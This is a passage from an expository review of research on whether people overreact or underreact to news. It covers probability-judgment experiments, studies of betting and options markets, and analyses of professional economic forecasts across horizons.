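The results provide little evidence on whether people overreact to news, because these markets had almost no news. The number of eggs never changed within a market, and apart from a small random disturbance, prices moved only because forecasts did. Evans and colleagues measured how far the price was from its fundamental value, not how far forecasts were from the best available forecast. Someone who knows that everyone else expects a price of 48 should predict a price close to 48, even if a chicken is worth 38. That forecast would be accurate but would also help keep the price too high.

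Their experiment therefore shows which horizon makes a market more stable. Investors who look ten periods ahead could overreact more to each piece of news, as in the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, and still keep prices closer to fundamental values because their forecasts affect today's price less.

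## Why do experiments on judging evidence often find underreaction?

People who forecast a computer-generated series usually overreact to its latest value. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have also studied how people use evidence to judge a hidden fact. Benjamin (2018) reviews this work in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, but concludes that underreaction is by far the more common error there. If the type of question or the strength of the evidence explains the difference, it might also explain why forecasts of the near and distant future err in different directions.

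### The standard task

Suppose one bag contains 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and another contains 30 red and 70 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random, draws a red ball from it and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one.

Before the draw, the odds that the bag is mostly red are 1 to 1. A red ball is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds by 7/3. The new odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. If the experimenter had instead picked from five bags, only one of them mostly red, the odds would have started at 1 to 4 and risen to 7 to 12, a probability of about 37%.

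Signal strength is how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief. In this task, researchers measure it as the logarithm of the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. For the red ball, the strength is 0.85. Useless evidence multiplies the odds by 1, so its strength is zero. The same scale can measure how strong a person perceives the evidence to be. Someone who answers 60% has multiplied the odds by only 1.5, a strength of 0.41, so they have treated the ball as about half as informative as it is.

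### Two questions about the same firm

One simple difference between the bag task and a survey of forecasters is that people in the bag task judge a hidden state instead of predicting a future outcome. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, tested whether this matters by asking the same people both kinds of question about the same evidence.

They recruited 279 participants online and showed each a series of imaginary firms. Every firm was either good or bad, and participants knew how many of each were in the pool it came from. They then saw one month's growth in the firm's share price or revenue. Growth averaged 100 at good firms and 0 at bad ones, with a standard deviation between 50 and 100. One month's growth did not depend on the previous month's. In one part of the experiment, participants gave the probability that the firm was good. In another,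 they saw the same growth figure and forecast the next month's growth.

Both questions have the same number as their correct answer. Suppose half the firms in the pool are good, the standard deviation is 100, and a firm's growth is 90. The probability that it is good is 60%, and the best forecast is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Participants had to pass a test on this formula before starting.

| | Underreacted | Nearly correct | Overreacted | Average change |
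|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the firm | 60.8% | 15.2% | 24.1% | 14.3 |
| Forecasting growth | 39.7% | 6.4% | 53.9% | 32.7 |
| Correct answer | | | | 23.3 |

On average, participants adjusted their answers by 61% of the correct amount when judging the firm and by 140% when forecasting. Mistaken beliefs about persistence cannot explain the gap, because the result was almost the same when 100 other people did a version in which the firm's type completely determined the outcome they were forecasting.

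The gap between people's forecasts and their judgments of the firm is better established than the overreaction in forecasts. When Fan and colleagues kept only answers that were between 0 and 100 and had moved in the right direction, forecasts no longer overreacted on average, but the gap remained. In another version, 140 people saw only whether the share price had gone up or down. Their forecasts underreacted on average, but less than their judgments of the firm did.

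### Shortcuts

Participants could have forecast correctly by reusing their answer about the firm, but the gap hardly changed when the researchers displayed that answer next to the forecast question. People seem to have used a different shortcut for each question.

When judging the firm, participants often ignored the evidence, leaving the probability unchanged in 30% of answers, compared with 22% of forecasts. Another 20% of forecasts were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the participant were certain of the firm's type. A further 12% repeated the growth figure itself. In the example, these three shortcuts give forecasts of 50, 100 and 90, when the right one is 60. The last two were rare when people judged the firm, and the gap would be much smaller without the shortcuts.

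Fan and colleagues think people choose a shortcut mainly because it resembles the kind of answer the question asks for. Growth of 90 and average growth of 100 are in the same units as the forecast, so people readily use them as answers, but neither looks like a probability. When the researchers changed the question about the firm so that it also asked for an expected value, more people used these two shortcuts and the gap shrank. In a 2022 version of the paper, they report that the gap disappeared when they made the forecast question look less like the figures on the screen.

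Timing may matter too. In another variant, participants estimated the previous month's growth instead of the next month's. The correct answer was unchanged, but fewer people repeated the latest figure and the gap narrowed. This is some evidence that people respond more strongly when an outcome lies in the future, though it does not show that the response grows as the outcome gets further away. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) mention similarity but not timing in the abstract of the published article.

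Outside the laboratory, people can use the same news to judge a hidden state or to forecast. Fan suggests in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* that researchers must first find out how people think about the problem they face. For example, an economist who estimates this year's growth in October is largely working out what has already happened, which resembles judging a hidden state, while one who estimates growth in five years is forecasting. If the two tasks produce different errors, forecasts could switch from underreaction to overreaction as the horizon lengthens. This would also fit Halperin and Mazlish's finding that consensus forecasts clearly underreact only for the current year.

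### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that the bag experiments found underreaction because they used strong evidence. In the studies Benjamin reviewed that used a single draw and two mirror-image bags, the correct probability for the more likely bag was never below 60%.

In one model, people know which way evidence points but are unsure how much it should change their minds. They estimate its strength roughly and, knowing the estimate is imperfect, adjust it towards what they consider a typical strength. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate the strength of strong evidence. Someone who could not judge strength at all would react equally to all good news.

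Augenblick and colleagues tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades. Participants saw a single card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from almost useless to nearly conclusive, and large, awkward deck sizes of 337 and 1,665 cards to discourage people from calculating exactly. This formula fitted the average answers closely:

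perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table converts the formula into probabilities, starting from 50%.

| Correct answer | Answer from the formula | Perceived strength ÷ true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

People went from overreacting to underreacting once the correct answer passed 64%. They treated the weakest evidence as roughly twice as strong as it was, but this moved their answers only about one percentage point too far. When the correct answer was 90%, their answers fell seven points short. Small overreactions could still add up for someone who receives weak news every day.

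People recognised evidence that was completely useless. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. A reluctance to leave an answer unchanged therefore does not explain the pattern.

In a second experiment with 500 people, the starting probability was a quarter, a third or a half. The crossover between overreaction and underreaction came at a signal that would justify moving from 50% to 68%. In both experiments, the pattern was stronger in people whose reactions were more erratic, and it weakened with practice. Both findings fit the idea that the pattern comes from uncertainty about how strong a signal is.

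Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after it scored or missed, and compared the answers with probabilities calculated from past games. A basket matters more near the end of a game, when the other team has less time to respond. The fans only partly accounted for this. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

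Basketball fans overreacted when the final result was far away and underreacted when it was close, the same pattern a horizon effect would produce. But signal strength changed along with the time remaining, so the basketball results cannot separate the two explanations. The same switch from overreaction to underreaction occurred in the card experiments, where the computer had already chosen the deck and participants did not have to predict anything, so the switch does not require a difference in time.

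### A test for changing probabilities

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the correct probability. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test that doesn't need it. Someone who updates correctly changes their mind only when they learn something, and on average learning makes them less uncertain. If a person's probabilities keep moving without approaching 0% or 100%, they are probably reacting too much.

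The test defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero once the answer is known. If someone updates correctly, their average movement equals the average fall in their uncertainty, whatever process generates the news.

In the red ball example, the correct answer is 70%. A person who gives that answer has moved from 0.5 to 0.7, a squared change of 0.04. If the experimenter then opens the bag, the person moves from 0.7 to 1 in 70% of cases and from 0.7 to 0 in the other 30%, so the average squared change is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The squared changes from the two steps add up to 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to zero.

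| Answer after the red ball | Movement after the ball | Average movement when the bag opens | Total | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underreaction) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 70% (correct) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% (overreaction) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Overreaction makes total movement too large because the person often has to reverse a big change. Underreaction makes it too small, though only slightly in this example. Someone who ignored the ball and stayed at 50% would also have a total of 0.25, so the test cannot detect complete neglect of the evidence.

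Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a person starts from a correct belief and receives one signal, overreaction produces excess movement in beliefs and underreaction produces too little. They find the same relationship over many periods if every signal is equally strong and equally likely to point either way. But other mistakes can also affect movement. For example, they show that neglecting starting probabilities tends to produce excess movement too.

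### Betting and options markets

Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to market prices. A bet that costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if a team wins implies that the team has a 25% chance. They used more than 5 million transactions from Betfair, a betting exchange, on about 260,000 sporting events between 2006 and 2014. They also used S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2018, which imply probabilities for the index's return over a given period.

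They couldn't observe how strong each item of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome was known as a proxy. Today's market news is weak evidence of where the index will be in three months but strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow. They divided each game, and the last 100 trading days before each set of options expired, into 24 equal periods. For each period, they compared average movement with the average fall in uncertainty.

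In all five sports, movement was greater than the fall in uncertainty early on, then became smaller than it before the end. In basketball this change happened around the end of the third quarter, about when the fans in the experiment had switched. In the options market, uncertainty barely fell until a few weeks before expiry, although the implied probabilities kept moving up and down. Movement became smaller than the fall in uncertainty only about ten trading days before expiry.

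The researchers regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. Correct updating would give a slope of one and a constant of zero. The constants were all positive, and the slopes ranged from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for ice hockey. For options the slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. Movement therefore increased with the amount of information, but by less than it would under correct updating.

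The options results are the closest this research comes to comparing forecast horizons, and they support a switch between underreaction and overreaction as the horizon changes. The switch came ten trading days before the outcome in the options results, but it comes after a year or more in consensus forecasts of the economy, so a horizon measured only in time cannot account for both. Differences in signal strength might, because economic news can remain informative about annual growth for much longer than a day's share prices remain informative about the level of the index.

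However, the market tests do not show that signal strength is the cause. Time to resolution is the only measure of strength in these data, so any direct effect of time would produce the same result.

### More possibilities and noisier signals

Most experiments with bags or decks offer only two possible answers. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of bags from two to eleven. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three, regardless of signal strength. Adding more bags increased both the share of people who overreacted and the size of the overreaction. Noisier signals also led to more overreaction, as Augenblick and colleagues found.

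Ba and colleagues explain this with two limits on thinking. People can consider only a few possibilities at once, so they concentrate on the one that the evidence most strongly suggests, which causes overreaction. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which causes underreaction. When there are only two possibilities, people leave little out, so imprecision has the larger effect and they underreact. They overreact when there are more possibilities, because the narrowing of attention then has the larger effect.

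People's reactions also depended on the starting probabilities. Even with only two bags, they overreacted to a ball that pointed to the less likely bag and underreacted to one that confirmed what they already expected. Surprising economic news may therefore produce overreaction where expected news of the same strength would not.

Adding possibilities can also weaken the evidence. Suppose an asset's price has either a 70% or a 30% chance of rising each month, and both are equally likely. After one rise, the estimated chance of another should go from 50% to 58%. If the chance could instead be 70, 60, 50, 40 or 30%, all equally likely, the estimate should go to 54%. A person who said 56% in both cases would underreact in the simple case and overreact in the complex one, even if they paid attention to the same things in both.

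Ba and colleagues argue that imprecise processing is only part of the explanation. On its own, it accounted well for people's answers when there were two bags but much less well when there were three. They also asked people for the probability of each bag, and the errors for individual bags matched the paper's predictions about which possibilities people would overweight.

Distant forecasts may well involve more possibilities and noisier signals than near ones. Many things could affect a company's profits in five years, and this quarter's results are weak evidence about most of them. Both features would increase overreaction at long horizons even if the horizon itself had no effect on how people react to news.

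### Neglecting more than one feature

The strength of news can depend on several features at once. When a series follows an AR(1) process with a known mean, the correct forecast revision depends on the size of the shock, the persistence of the series and the forecast horizon. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) finds that when people pay too little attention to one of these features, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but that neglecting several can lead them to overreact to both.

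*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) gives details from an earlier version. Participants saw an imaginary company's monthly profits, which had a persistence of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Some forecast its future profits, and others judged whether the company was good or bad.

In their model, people start from a default value for each feature and adjust only part of the way to the true one. For forecasts, people started from a default persistence of 0.9 and adjusted 40% of the way to the true persistence. For the size of the shock, they started from a medium one and adjusted 80% of the way. The table shows what these figures imply for next month's forecast if a medium shock is one standard deviation.

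| Persistence | Shock | Correct revision | Predicted revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.14 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.04 | +0.84 |

At a persistence of 0.9, people show the usual pattern of overreacting to the small shock and underreacting to the large one. At 0.1, they overreact to both, and by more points to the large shock. They notice that it is large but not that its effect will soon disappear. Relative to the correct revision, however, they overreact more to the small shock, by a factor of about ten, compared with five for the large one. Whether this case reverses the usual pattern therefore depends on whether researchers measure overreaction as a difference or a ratio.

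The experiment also tested the signal-strength explanation. When a series is more persistent, its latest shock is more informative about future profits but less informative about whether the company is good, because a high figure may only be left over from earlier months. If signal strength determines the error, greater persistence should reduce overreaction in forecasts and increase it in judgments of the company. Bastianello and Imas found both effects.

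People may also pay too little attention to the forecast horizon. Suppose 80% of a shock persists from each year to the next, and people treat every horizon as if it were halfway between its true length and three years. They would treat a one-year horizon as two years and expect 0.8² = 64% of the shock to remain, when the correct figure is 80%. They would treat a five-year horizon as four years and expect 0.8⁴ = 41% to remain, when the correct figure is 33%. They would therefore underreact at the short horizon and overreact at the long one.

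### Distance or signal strength?

These experiments support Halperin and Mazlish's suggestion that weak signals might explain the overreaction in distant forecasts. Today's news contains little information about the distant future, so the cause could be weak signals rather than the length of the horizon.

In the earlier inflation example, inflation rose by 2 points with a persistence of 0.8, so the correct revisions were 1.6 points for next year and 0.66 for five years ahead. Forecasters who always went halfway between the correct revision and a default of 1 point would choose 1.3 and 0.83, so they would underreact at the short horizon and overreact at the long one. The switch comes after about three years, when the correct revision is 1 point. It would come after one year if persistence were 0.5 and after more than thirteen if it were 0.95. With persistence at 0.8, a rise of 4 points would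 delay the switch from three years to six. If time had a direct effect, the switch would come at the same horizon in all these cases.

Other evidence also supports signal strength as the explanation. In the time-series experiments, overreaction in one-period-ahead forecasts fell steadily as the series became more persistent, even though the horizon stayed the same.

But signal strength cannot be the only factor. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, participants reacted too little or too much to the same evidence, depending on the question. In the time-series experiments, people did not clearly underreact when forecasting one period ahead, even when shocks were permanent, so strong news does not always lead to underreaction. Research on hidden states also defines strength by the change in odds, while research on forecasts defines it by the size of the correct revision. Augenblick and colleagues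 suggest that their model could apply to forecasts but leave that extension to later work.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment must vary the horizon and signal strength independently. An ordinary AR(1) process cannot keep signal strength constant as the horizon changes, because the correct revision shrinks with every additional period. If shocks are permanent, the correct revision is the same at every horizon, but distant outcomes are harder to predict, so the news still explains less of their variation.

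The firms that Fan and colleagues used would avoid both problems. A good firm stays good, and its growth in each month is independent of the last, so one month's figure is exactly as informative about month 100 as about next month. The best forecast and the uncertainty around it are also the same for both months. Researchers could ask some participants about next month and others about month 100, with the same wording, the same display and payment on the same date. If those forecasting month 100 overreacted more, signal strength could not be the reason. Researchers could then vary the standard deviation of growth to measure the effect of signal strength at each horizon.

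## Does the bias depend on how far ahead the forecast looks or on how long ago the news arrived?

Forecasters keep revising for months or years after a piece of news, so two forecasts can differ both in how far ahead they look and in how long ago the news arrived. The claim that forecasters underreact at first and overreact later can therefore mean that, on the day of the news, forecasts of the near future change too little and forecasts of the distant future change too much. It can also mean that forecasts with a fixed horizon, such as one year ahead, move too little at first and later overshoot.

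Suppose an unexpected order raises a company's profits by $16 million this year, and the effect halves each year after that. The table shows the effect that two imaginary analysts predict, in millions of dollars, if no other news arrives.

| Forecast made | Forecast for | Correct answer | Analyst with a horizon pattern | Analyst with a delay pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | 1 year ahead | 8 | 6 | 6 |
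| On the day | 3 years ahead | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 years later | 1 year ahead | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 years later | 3 years ahead | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The analyst whose bias depends on the horizon predicts 75% of the correct effect one year ahead and 150% three years ahead, however old the news is. The analyst whose bias depends on the delay predicts 75% of the correct effect on the day the news arrives and 150% two years later, however far ahead the forecast looks.

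The two patterns imply opposite revisions. A three-year-ahead forecast made on the day of the news and a one-year-ahead forecast made two years later are for the same year's profits. Over those two years, the analyst with the horizon pattern lowers the forecast from 3 to 1.5, while the analyst with the delay pattern raises it from 1.5 to 3.

### Forecasts three quarters ahead after a shock

The main evidence that the bias depends on how long ago the news arrived comes from *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). Angeletos, Huo and Sastry used median forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2017, along with two series of shocks, which are unexpected changes in the economy that researchers isolate statistically. One series accounts for as much as possible of the movement in unemployment over the business cycle, and the other does the same for inflation.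 They then estimated the average path of the outcome after each shock and the average path of forecasts made three quarters ahead.

Unemployment peaked about three quarters after the shock and returned to normal by about the twelfth quarter. Forecasts rose too little at first and then came down too slowly. The average forecast error changed from positive to negative 4.14 quarters after the shock for unemployment and 6.43 quarters after it for inflation. With a more flexible estimation method, the changes came at 4.87 and 7.79 quarters.

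These figures refer to when the outcomes occurred, and forecasters made the forecasts three quarters earlier. They therefore stopped underreacting to the unemployment shock within one or two quarters, and to the inflation shock within about three to five. The positive errors in the quarter of the shock and the next two are not evidence of underreaction, because forecasters made those forecasts before the shock. Some of the remaining underreaction may be due to late data, since forecasters who answer the survey in the quarter of the shock have not yet seen most official figures for that quarter.

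The overshooting is better established for unemployment than for inflation. It also appeared in Blue Chip forecasts, in data from 1984 onwards, and after shocks to technology, oil prices and investment. But when Angeletos and colleagues isolated the two main shocks differently, the evidence remained strong for unemployment and became very weak for inflation. The margins of error they report are also narrow because they cover only one standard error on each side.

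To examine the horizon separately, they compared forecasts made in the quarter of the shock. Forecasts for that quarter and for each of the next four responded too little. Over horizons of up to a year, they therefore found that the bias varied with the time since the news arrived, but did not switch to overreaction at longer horizons. For unemployment, though, forecasters expected the shock's effect to last longer than it did, which partly offset their underreaction in the more distant forecasts.

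### How one pair of mistakes produces both patterns

Angeletos and colleagues explain the delay by combining noisy private signals with overestimated persistence. The noise makes the average forecast adjust slowly to a shock. As the signals accumulate, forecasters learn how large the shock was, but they keep expecting too much of it to remain because they overestimate its persistence.

For example, suppose a shock has a persistence of 0.8 a quarter, forecasters believe the figure is 0.9, and they give a weight of 0.4 to each quarter's new signal. Their average estimate of the current deviation from the mean is then

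new estimate = 0.6 × (0.9 × last quarter's estimate) + 0.4 × actual deviation

To forecast h quarters ahead, they multiply this estimate by 0.9ʰ, when they should multiply it by 0.8ʰ. The table shows the average forecast as a percentage of the correct one, so figures below 100% mean underreaction.

| Quarters since the shock | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 3 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
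|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 57% | 103% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 95% | 172% |
| 2 | 85% | 96% | 121% | 219% |
| 4 | 106% | 119% | 151% | 272% |

Forecasts three quarters ahead underreact for two surveys and then overreact, much as the unemployment forecasts did. In the quarter of the shock, forecasts also switch from underreaction to overreaction as the horizon lengthens, but only at about eight quarters. A survey that stops at four quarters would not show this switch. So the unemployment results are compatible with Halperin and Mazlish's finding that consensus forecasts overreact at horizons of two years or more, although they don't confirm it.

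The delayed overshoot requires both mistakes. If signals were accurate, forecasters would overreact immediately. If signals were noisy but forecasters judged persistence correctly, their forecasts would approach the right answer from below and never pass it.

This account offers another explanation for Kohlhas and Walther's finding that average forecasts seem to underreact to news in general but overreact to the latest outcome. The regression on revisions and the regression on the latest outcome average the same sequence of errors with different weights. Forecasters make their largest revisions soon after a shock, when forecasts still lag, so the regression on revisions mostly picks up the lag. The outcome stays unusual for longer, so the regression on the latest outcome gives more weight to the later overshoot.

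The data support this only weakly. In the survey forecasts of unemployment, the slope on the latest outcome was −0.06 (standard error 0.06). When Angeletos and colleagues used only the movements in unemployment that came from their main shock, the slope was −0.26, but its standard error was 0.14.

### When the effect of the news builds up slowly

Noise may not be necessary for a delay. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, followed consensus Blue Chip forecasts after news about oil supply that raised oil prices by 10%. Output took nearly twelve quarters to fall to its lowest point. In the quarter of the news, forecasts of output one year ahead fell by 0.1%, when the eventual fall was 0.3%. After about twelve quarters, the forecasts overreacted. Forecasts at every horizon from one quarter to one year underreacted first and overreacted later, so differences in horizon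 cannot explain the change.

Forecasts of consumer prices at the same horizons overreacted to the same oil news from the start. Cai attributes both results to a habit of expecting the current value to continue.

Suppose a shock lowers output by 1% this year, 2% next year and 3% the year after, and the effect then shrinks to 2%, 1% and zero. Someone who expects each year's shortfall to continue unchanged predicts 1% for next year, but the actual shortfall is 2%. A year later, the same person predicts 2%, and the actual shortfall is 3%. In the third year, the person predicts 3% and the shortfall shrinks to 2%, so underreaction has become overreaction. If a shock instead raises prices by 3% immediately and the effect then shrinks to 2%, 1% and zero, the same habit causes overreaction from the first year.

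In the year of the output shock, the habit also makes the bias depend on how far ahead the forecast looks, because a constant prediction of 1% is too small for the next three years and too large from the fifth year on.

If Cai is right, forecasts should start to overshoot around the time the effect of the shock peaks, and the timing fits. In the study by Angeletos and colleagues, the effect on unemployment peaked after about three quarters, and the forecast errors changed sign one or two quarters later. The peak and the sign change both came around twelve quarters after the oil news.

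The immediate overreaction of price forecasts is consistent with noisy information, but only if the amount of noise differs between variables. Cai argues that theories combining noise with overreaction cannot explain it, but the model of Angeletos and colleagues allows immediate overreaction if people learn quickly enough. Forecasters may have had much better information about prices than about output, since anyone can see the price of fuel.

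### Following one outcome until it arrives

All these results depend on shocks that researchers identified afterwards, and forecasters may not have been able to recognise them at the time. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Impulse Responses*, avoid this problem by starting from something forecasters certainly know, which is their own revision. They take one outcome, such as growth in the last quarter of 2025, and ask how the errors in successive forecasts of it depend on an earlier revision. For each number of quarters j after that revision, they estimate

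error in the forecast made j quarters later = constant + Bⱼ × original revision

The sequence B₀, B₁, B₂, … is the behavioural impulse response. B₀ is the usual error-revision coefficient, and the later values show how much of the initial mistake remains. If a forecaster wrongly raises a forecast from 0 to 1 and returns it to 0 the next quarter, B₀ is −1 and all the later values are zero. If the forecaster never corrects the mistake, every value is −1. The difference between neighbouring values is the later revision that the original revision predicts. A forecaster who uses information correctly has zeros throughout.

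Kelly and colleagues applied this to individual forecasts of 15 series in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. On average, forecasters overreacted when they revised a forecast for three quarters ahead. They corrected about 60% of the overreaction by the next quarter, but about 40% still remained a quarter after that. If the original forecast was 0.35 points too high, for example, it was still about 0.14 points too high two surveys later. Random noise that disappears by the next survey could explain the part that forecasters corrected quickly, but not the part that remained.

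Stock analysts corrected their overreaction more slowly. After revising their forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings six quarters ahead, they corrected only about 20% of the overreaction in the first quarter, and more than half remained a year later. Bouchaud and colleagues had found underreaction in analysts' forecasts. Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of consensus forecasts and annual earnings, but that study also found that the typical individual analyst underreacted.

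Testing the whole sequence detects many more biased forecasters than testing B₀ alone. For forecasts three quarters ahead, almost 60% of the professional forecasters failed the test of the whole sequence, compared with less than 20% for the standard error-revision test. Both figures are adjusted for the number of tests. But a forecaster can fail the longer test because of predictable errors in either direction at any point, so not all of the 60% necessarily overreact. Testing several coefficients at once can also flag too many unbiased forecasters when each person has a short record.

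People seem to correct their overreactions at very different speeds. When Kelly and colleagues divided the forecasters who overreacted into three groups by speed of correction, the fastest group had eliminated the mistake within two quarters, while the slowest still had 95% of it. The true differences are probably smaller, because the researchers sorted people by the same estimates they then compared, so someone whose estimated speed was low by chance would land in the slowest group.

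A behavioural impulse response cannot by itself separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of time since the news, because the horizon of a forecast for a fixed outcome shortens each time the forecaster updates it. In the profit example, the analyst with the horizon pattern first raises the forecast for year three by 3, which is 1 too much, so B₀ is −0.33. Two years later, the forecast is 0.5 too low, and the coefficient is +0.17. The overreaction has disappeared, although the analyst has learned nothing. The improvement that Kelly and colleagues found could likewise mean either that forecasters notice their mistakes or that they overreact less when the outcome is closer.

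### Taking shocks one at a time

Kučinskas and Peters (2018), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, propose measuring the reaction to each shock separately at each date after it. The forecast error after a shock equals the shock's actual effect minus its expected effect, apart from later shocks that nobody could foresee. The average error one quarter after a shock, two quarters after it and so on therefore measures the bias at each date. Researchers need to know whether the shock raises or lowers the outcome, but not the full process. Kučinskas and Peters use the word "horizon" for the time since the shock, and all the forecasts in their application look one quarter ahead.

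A single error-revision coefficient can hide opposite biases, as in the earlier example of analysts who overreact to good news and underreact to bad news. It can also have the wrong sign when forecasters only ever overreact. Suppose a shock should raise next quarter's inflation by 1 point. Forecasters raised their prediction by 1.6 points when the shock arrived last quarter, and have now cut that increase to 1.3. The revision and the average error are both −0.3. Their matching signs look like underreaction, although forecasters have only been slow to undo an earlier overreaction. If a new shock of equal size arrives this quarter and forecasters respond to it correctly, the coefficient across all their revisions is still positive, at about 0.08.

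This matters for the claimed switch between horizons, because slow correction of long-horizon overreaction could make short-horizon forecasts appear to underreact. Halperin and Mazlish's regression partly guards against this by including the previous forecast. In the example, including it would reduce the revision coefficient to zero and leave a negative coefficient on the previous forecast, which correctly indicates that forecasters had overreacted.

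Kučinskas and Peters applied their method to inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the consensus forecast underreacted to news for up to a year. Four quarters after an unexpected rise in inflation of one standard deviation, it was still too low by about 0.3 standard deviations. Individual forecasters overreacted to information or opinions that others did not share, as measured by their departures from the consensus, but only for about one quarter.

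The published version of the paper, *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (2024), likewise reports underreaction to shocks that affect everyone and overreaction to individual ones. *Firm Expectations and News* (2023) finds a similar difference among German and Italian firms, which overreact to news about themselves and underreact to news about the whole economy. This difference helps reconcile the immediate overreaction that Kelly and colleagues found with the initial lag that Angeletos and colleagues found. Individual revisions contain a lot of private news, whereas the consensus after an economy-wide shock mostly reflects news that concerns everyone.

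Kučinskas and Peters also examined surprise changes in US monetary policy up to 2007. Forecasters underreacted most clearly to surprises that were 8 to 16 quarters old, missing about half of the effect on inflation. Monetary policy takes about two years to affect inflation, so there was little to underreact to before then. After the main unemployment shock, by contrast, forecasters began to overreact within about two quarters. The direction of the error therefore depends on how quickly the news takes effect as well as on how old it is.

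## Which theories of how people think predict a horizon effect?

Someone who exaggerates the latest news, overestimates persistence or misjudges the long-run mean will overreact when forecasting the next period. These mistakes affect forecasts of later periods differently, so comparing horizons can help tell them apart.

Suppose an AR(1) process with a persistence of 0.6 has been at its mean of zero and then rises by 1 point. The correct forecast for h periods later is 0.6ʰ points. The table shows how many points too high the forecast is if the forecaster makes only one of the mistakes. Each mistake is just large enough to make the one-period forecast 0.15 points too high.

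| Periods ahead | Correct forecast | Exaggerates the news | Overestimates persistence | Misjudges the long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

### Exaggerating the latest news

According to the theory of diagnostic expectations, people overestimate the probability of whatever has just become more likely. They act as if they multiplied each outcome's correct probability by (new probability ÷ old probability)^θ and then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. θ measures the strength of the bias and is zero for someone without it. If news raises the probability of a recession from 10% to 30%, a person with θ = 0.5 believes the probability is 46%.

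For a numerical forecast, the standard version of the theory gives

forecast = correct forecast + θ × (correct forecast − previous correct forecast)

In an AR(1) process, a shock changes the correct forecast h periods ahead by ρʰ times the shock's size, so the excess response is θρʰ times the shock's size. People therefore respond 1 + θ times as strongly as they should at every horizon. In the table, θ is 0.25.

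The error-revision coefficient doesn't depend on the horizon either. When a new shock arrives, forecasters exaggerate it and stop exaggerating the previous one, so that

revision = ρʰ × [(1 + θ) × new shock − θρ × previous shock]

predictable error = −ρʰ × θ × new shock

The coefficient is the covariance of the error and the revision divided by the variance of the revision. Since the shocks are independent and equally variable, the covariance is proportional to −θ(1 + θ)ρ²ʰ and the variance to [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]ρ²ʰ. The horizon appears only in ρ²ʰ, which cancels:

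coefficient = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]

With θ = 0.5 and a persistence of 0.8, the coefficient is −0.31 whether the forecast is for next year or for ten years ahead. Bordalo and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for individuals who see the truth only through noisy private signals.

If a series has no persistence (ρ = 0), the correct forecast never changes, so the theory predicts no bias because there is no change to exaggerate. In the time-series experiments, however, people forecast such a series as if its persistence were 0.45.

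The theory also has trouble explaining differences between survey forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that forecasts of long-term interest rates overreact more because those rates are less persistent than short-term ones. But persistence has little effect on the coefficient in the theory's formula. With θ = 0.5, lowering persistence from 1 to 0.8 only changes the coefficient from −0.30 to −0.31. To match the coefficients in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Bordalo and colleagues needed a θ of 0.25 for the ten-year Treasury rate and −0.23 for the three-month rate, where a negative θ means underreaction. They acknowledge that the theory may need a separate cause of individual underreaction.

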